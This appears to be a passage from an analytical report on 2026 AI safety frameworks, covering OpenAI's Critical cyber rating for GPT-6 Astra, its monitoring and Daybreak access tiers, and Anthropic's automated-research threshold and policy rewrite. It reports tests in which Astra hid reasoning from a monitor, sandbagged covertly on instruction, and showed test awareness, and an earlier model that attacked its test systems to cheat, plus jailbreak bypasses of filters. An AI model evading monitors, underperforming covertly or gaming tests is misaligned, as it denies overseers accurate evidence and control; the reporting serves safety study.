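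The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. An hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause, which may be too long if the model can do damage in minutes.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Constantin overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work used half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would use the equivalent of 10 percent of the total. That is still a lot of computing for a safeguard that also covers models nobody outside the company can use.

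OpenAI also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which mainly linked each capability level to a list of safeguards. The company wanted the new version to cover monitoring, alignment and security together, throughout training and after release. It gave no date for the revision.

The announcement came during a dispute about who was doing this work. On August 17, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this the next day and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

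Both sides agree that separate senior staff were responsible for the different risks, but they disagree about whether this amounted to disbanding the team. This arrangement can work well if someone still compares the risks and has the authority to delay a release. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still made a recommendation and the company's leaders made the decision, as the framework requires.

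### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's finding of September 1 is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later.

OpenAI had retired the tests it used for the High level because models had become too good at them. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI suspected that the score was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that instead.

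To check, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

Other tests showed a large improvement over one generation. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two in this table:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
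| Breaking software of the kinds used to isolate AI models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The definition of Critical concerns hardened, real-world systems, so none of these results settles whether Astra met it. To judge that, OpenAI relied mostly on its own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common research tools, then let it work with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

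After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days in a widely used browser and combined them into an exploit that took control of the computer. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a zero-day in a hardened operating system and use it to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and did not name the products.

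Irregular's results were less clear. Astra found serious zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let strangers read and change data in a widely used system. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's partly because Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it access to the web.

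OpenAI was right to count the results as meeting the threshold, although a strict reader could argue that they fell short. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the successes that OpenAI described in detail involved one browser and one operating system. But browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, so a model that can break both will probably succeed against many weaker systems. The case is stronger because the results came from only a few weeks of testing.

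These tests give much stronger evidence than the biology tests of Claude Opus 4. A high score on a written plan for a biological weapon does not show whether anyone could carry it out, whereas a working exploit on the official version of a browser directly demonstrates the dangerous ability. OpenAI could therefore move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days. It still does not know how many people would try to misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

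### The release and its restrictions

In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It therefore never publicly classified Astra as Critical while considering the safeguards inadequate, which is the situation the framework's halt was written for. It had restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before the post. OpenAI described many specific safeguards, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

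The safeguards had to deal with both people using Astra to attack hardened systems and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI considered three catastrophic misuse scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

At launch, general users could get Astra's help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but not with exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for exploits and added filters that can block an answer while Astra is writing it. Without those filters, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried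 to break the full set of safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and added protections against them.

OpenAI reserves the strongest functions for vetted users of its Daybreak programme. The programme has two levels of access, Blue and Red, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August. The system card shows how much the first level changes what users can do:

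| Type of request | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test of advanced and largely unrestricted cyber tasks. OpenAI first gave Blue access to a small group of testers and planned to expand it later.

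Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started through OpenAI's API stops.

Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, and rated it Critical as well. Only selected customers with Daybreak Red access could use it at first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). A Critical rating no longer meant an extraordinary pause, since OpenAI already had a way to release such models and was using it again.

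### What remained uncertain

OpenAI's most costly safeguard depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release. When testers just told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed more of the attacks that testers had told Astra to carry out. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

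OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI's experiments show that it might not notice if Astra held back on tests, though it had no evidence that Astra did so on its own initiative. This weakens findings that a model is below a threshold. The same system card places Astra below Critical for biological weapons and below High for AI self-improvement, partly because of low scores. The finding that Astra is Critical for cyberattacks is not weakened, since a model cannot fake a working exploit by holding back.

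The evidence of Astra's good behavior has a similar weakness, because some of that behavior may be specific to tests. OpenAI modelled a test on the July incident, giving models very difficult tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But in a separate study of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about 9 percent of cases, more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

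The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra would succeed.

OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions also had gaps. It did not cover one of the company's older developer interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer interface, it could send an alert but could not automatically stop the model.

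### From release decisions to training decisions

Revising the framework took longer than the Astra decision. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a full safety case eventually. The company was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

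The proposal would change when a developer has to provide evidence. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest requirements apply once a model has reached Critical. A rule covering every frontier training run would apply before anyone knew how capable the resulting model would be. This acts on the main lesson of the July incident, but developers would have to provide evidence for more runs, including those that turn out to be harmless.

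OpenAI took further steps in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because it concluded that isolated computing environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company also let four outside organisations, including METR, begin assessing its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits for all leading developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

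### Why a cyber threshold is hard to set

Few people have a good reason to ask for instructions for a biological weapon, but security teams need to find flaws and often to write exploits, which show whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. A filter that blocks exploits therefore hinders some of the people best placed to prevent attacks. Vetting them helps but favours organisations that can get through the process. Filters can also miss an attacker who splits an operation into steps that each look like ordinary security work.

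Anthropic's policy has formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company nevertheless made a one-off judgement that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. It later restricted direct access to Mythos 5.1 as well.

Both companies therefore gave defenders access first. Anthropic could act without first deciding whether a model met a definition, but it had no published cyber threshold that outsiders could use to check its decision. Critics of OpenAI can at least argue about whether Astra broke into "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's threshold also gave it a reason to tighten controls while Astra was still in development, which a decision about access at release would not have done.

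Restricted access helps only until open models catch up, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate will take a few months at most. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. It is offering defenders $1 billion in credits for its models through *Daybreak*.

Defenders can do a lot in a few months. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. Users who install those fixes will stay protected against attacks on those flaws, even if attackers later have an equally capable model. Restricting a biology model for a few months has no such lasting benefit unless governments use the time to build other defences.

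But many organisations install fixes slowly or never. The same model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a flaw is public, an attacker with a similar model could quickly write an exploit and use it against anyone who has not updated. The head start may therefore help a company with a large security team but leave a hospital running old software no safer when the open models arrive.

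Whether a model reaches the Critical threshold also depends on how secure the software is. If defenders use AI to remove most of the flaws from browsers and operating systems, a model with Astra's skills might no longer be able to break in, and would fall below Critical even though the model itself hadn't changed. A weaker model might reach Critical if developers use AI to write large amounts of insecure code. OpenAI would have to repeat its expert tests on current software to find out whether a model's level had changed.

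## Automated AI research: Anthropic's threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, even though no quick test shows whether AI is speeding up AI research. The effect appears only in a whole company's progress over many months, whereas a working exploit shows within days that a model can break into a browser. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on the performance of any model it already had.

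### From self-copying to faster research

Most safeguards assume that people can restrict a model, retrain it or switch it off, which they can do only while they control the computers it runs on. A model that could copy its weights elsewhere and acquire its own money and computing power might be very hard to stop. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, therefore treated early signs of this ability as one of its triggers for ASL-3. Testers can give models simplified versions of these tasks on isolated computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes scores on such tasks and on simplified AI research.

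A copy of a model is no more capable than the original, though, and it needs a lot of hardware to run. Anthropic later focused on what a model could do for AI research. Its May 2025 policy set one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Faster AI research leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. If the pace doubles, a model that the company expected in a year arrives in six months, but its safeguards may take as long to build as before. Anthropic also warns that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind its risk assessments, so a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Faster research would also bring benefits sooner, including better defences, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

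Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation to bring very rapid progress and weaker human control. Others see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

A threshold based on replacing a junior researcher can miss much of the danger, because a model can speed up a whole team even if it can't do anyone's entire job. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed with the report that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought it had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

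### The two-part test

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, one of two ways to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines a competitive cost as within a factor of five.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

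Unlike the staff-replacement test, the doubling test measures how fast the company is progressing rather than what its models can do. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without a model that could replace even one researcher. The standard of proof is also fairly low, since AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible.

In principle, the threshold covers any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. But Anthropic assesses only AI research for now, because it is easier to measure and probably suits the models best.

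### Why a doubled rate means 81 times

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing used for training triples, and better methods make each unit of computing 3 times as effective. Together, these increase what researchers call effective compute 9-fold (3 × 3). Two normal years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

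AI helps mainly with the methods. If computing still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of improvement in one. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of improvement in methods to double the overall pace of progress.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally. In this model, making researchers u times as productive makes methods improve √u times as fast. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, the overall pace of progress, compared with normal, is then

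(1 + √u) / 2

| Researchers' output | Overall pace | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 9× |
| 2× | 1.2 | 14× |
| 4× | 1.5 | 27× |
| 9× | 2 | 81× |

In the model, doubling researchers' output raises the overall pace of progress by only about 20 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, and researchers would need a smaller speedup to reach the same pace if experiments took less computing. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes researchers' output from the overall pace of progress, but it doesn't use the model.

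Cotra estimates that researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive to double the overall pace, and more productive still to keep it there. When researchers work faster, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Cotra suggests that the figure may now be about 10, but calls this very uncertain.

### August 2026: faster, but not by a factor of two

In its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from other causes, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trends had continued.

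The report included Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, and that the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

A general index of ability can apparently fail to reflect gains in the work that the threshold is about. On Anthropic's index, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Claude Mythos 5, by thezvi's calculation. But on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

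The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still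 leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it presented as clear a result that the company itself considered close. Readers also waited nearly four months for the correction, from July 15 until METR's review. At twice the earlier pace, a company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months.

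### METR's estimate for October 2026

METR published a second, broader study on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

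Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
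| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters more. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well but gave very different answers.

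METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI was mostly helping people do their research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although some researchers had seen "signs of life".

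### How Anthropic came to say that it had met the threshold

Anthropic announced its decision in a prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold.

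The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The system card is compatible with the prospectus because it covers one model, while the prospectus describes the company's expected pace. A series of models can be speeding up research even if the newest one would not meet the threshold alone.

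A company has good reason to count expected progress, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when it developed the models. If it waits for a clear trend, it will decide late. Anthropic had just admitted making that mistake before, and it avoided repeating it by acting on a forecast.

But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's public assessment. The policy also does not specify whether "expect" means that a company considers something more likely than not or almost certain.

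### What the threshold required

Anthropic's own plans for this threshold are mostly about watching its research more closely. They include:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or models
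- systematic checks of Claude's behavior and tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programmes together
- public reports on this work, with outside review.

The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

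Meeting the threshold therefore did not require Anthropic to stop training. The policy requires delay only in narrow circumstances, which depend on what competitors are doing. Two days after the announcement, Zinner found no separate statement about it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. There was no public sign that the decision had slowed its research or led to new safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused some training in August after the Hugging Face break-in.

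Counting expected progress toward the threshold also makes it unclear when Anthropic needs a full outside review. The company must get one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has said that it met the threshold but that its newest model did not, so it could argue that it has no highly capable model yet and that the requirement does not apply. That would defeat much of the purpose of acting on a forecast. The simplest solution would be to require the review as soon as the company decides that it has met the threshold, whether through a model's current capabilities or through expected progress.

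The lack of immediate consequences probably made the announcement easier. If a company had to halt its most important work once its rate of progress doubled, it would have a strong reason to keep finding that the increase was just short of double.

### Surveys and lines of code

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them. METR considered the survey in the February Risk Report weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

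A later survey suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made employees about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. By October the figure had risen to 12 times, but it came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

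Cotra points out that her estimate of 12 is surprisingly close to the economic model's 10. This is mildly encouraging, but both numbers are rough. Her estimate also assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace, so it cannot independently confirm the doubling.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding.

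Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the code figure implies for research, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output in every model Kwa tried. In the simple model above, however, a doubling would raise the overall pace by only about a fifth.

The interviews give a better idea of how AI might help. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

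### What the index can show

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from when the measurements start. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up similarly until late 2025, so Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit a year later. Coding agents could not have caused OpenAI's speedup because they were not yet good enough.

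Epoch AI had already found signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times for all developers also fits this explanation, because the earlier period would then include OpenAI's faster progress. METR offers other possible explanations for the lower estimate, including that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later, and METR could not publish its reasons for attributing this to AI.

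The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single large jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. That would still be a serious acceleration, but not a doubling.

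All these estimates rely on benchmarks that are becoming too easy for the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported on November 20 that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models. And tasks with clear answers leave out much of research, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

### Separating AI from staff and computing

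METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is far less sure how much of the acceleration was due to AI rather than other factors, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about this.

How much of the speedup AI caused affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold by October, because the policy compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase of 0.9. Other causes then added 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the actual pace was only about 1.6 times that. At the top of METR's plausible range, a pace of 3, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1.

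On this reading, METR's central figures put Anthropic below the threshold in October, which may be one reason the company relied on expected progress. Cotra interprets the same findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. The policy's wording allows both views. For example, it does not make clear whether the "fastest rate" observed without AI's help means Anthropic's own fastest progress or the whole industry's. METR's figures may also understate the acceleration, because AI was already giving researchers some help by 2025 and the earlier period may therefore overstate the pace without AI.

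Outsiders cannot settle this with the published evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, publishing it could worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect, but redacting it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests.

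METR's judgement deserves some weight, because it saw the hidden evidence and took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable.

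### OpenAI's self-improvement category

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024.

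OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. OpenAI would have to halt development at Critical, whereas Anthropic's threshold calls mainly for monitoring, security research and reports.

The High level looks easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, since a good assistant could double each researcher's output without greatly increasing the overall pace of research. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra below High, two months before Anthropic said it had met its own threshold. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating its research, but the companies also measure different things. OpenAI relied partly on Astra's test scores, which could miss deliberate underperformance or a speedup from thousands of copies working alongside a company's staff.

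## Safeguards a company cannot deliver alone: Anthropic's 2026 policy change

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy after concluding that it could not deliver some of the safeguards it had promised, and that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe. When Anthropic decided in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the new policy did not require it to stop any training, though the earlier one might have.

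### What Anthropic changed

Before the rewrite, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to delay such models until the measures were ready. Williams and Freund point out that the new version drops this language.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

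Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for all developers hardly differ for weapons that people already know how to make. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, and expects them to meet the industry standard. The plans and recommendations differ more for more capable models. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security at about RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights. Its own plan for such a model is to extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

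Anthropic also stopped listing the controls required at future levels, having found that approach too rigid. It now says developers should instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and thinks third parties should eventually judge them.

The policy change did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Four revisions followed in less than five months, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. One revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. The July revision specified that the company has not met the AI research threshold if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress at its usual pace.

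### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic added two instruments to make up for what it removed. One is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers all the company's public models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where it departed from the practices in its last report.

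These rules have produced some unflattering disclosures. The August 2026 report revealed that Anthropic's biological filters had not covered its contractors, and thezvi's review of the report also discusses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Neither problem has much to do with whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a policy built only on thresholds might never have led to their disclosure.

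The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. At first, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted text. Since July, Anthropic has instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees, because some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change is understandable, but Anthropic also relies on those employees to object if the public version hides too much.

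The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades itself on these goals and says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it cannot reach them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to motivate people well enough, though less than the threat of having to stop training would. Some colleagues doubted the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments.

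Anthropic could have made stricter commitments without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggest that the company commit to minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals and require a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability.

### Security that Anthropic could not reach in time

Karnofsky's case for the change, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, starts with the difficulty of meeting the old policy's security requirements. People generally understood that policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the higher thresholds for weapons and AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or offering the models only in very limited settings.

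He quotes RAND's finding that its level 5 is "currently not possible". The finding doesn't quite apply, since Anthropic's recommendations ask for roughly level 4. But even one of the policy's harshest critics in the comments, whom others address as Oli, supports the conclusion. He had told Anthropic's staff for years that they could not keep out state hackers, and says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. When another commenter suggested keeping the most advanced research on protected servers, the reply was that building them would halt frontier training for months or years.

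The critics mostly accept that the target was unrealistic, but object that Anthropic should have known. Oli argues that if the company misjudged what it could do in computer security, a fairly well understood field, its confidence about misaligned AI deserves less trust. Oli also says the promise misled people outside the company, some of whom argued for racing China on the assumption that China could not steal the resulting models. Another commenter, who had discussed AI security with many funders and policy people, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy, so it is unclear how many plans depended on it.

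Karnofsky concludes that public goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, citing the resistance to jailbreaks that Anthropic built for ASL-3. But one commenter's team later got past the biological filters with about 40 hours of work, an effort that would deter a casual user but not a serious weapons programme. The team reported the flaw, which has since been patched.

### A costly trigger distorts the assessment

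Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to be rid of that pressure.

He is arguing for a change he wanted, so his account needs other support, and the policy's changelog offers a little. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the general form of its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and both may be sound. For the second, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk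 of many people misusing one. But a company that finds a requirement hard to meet can rewrite it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company was fixing a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet.

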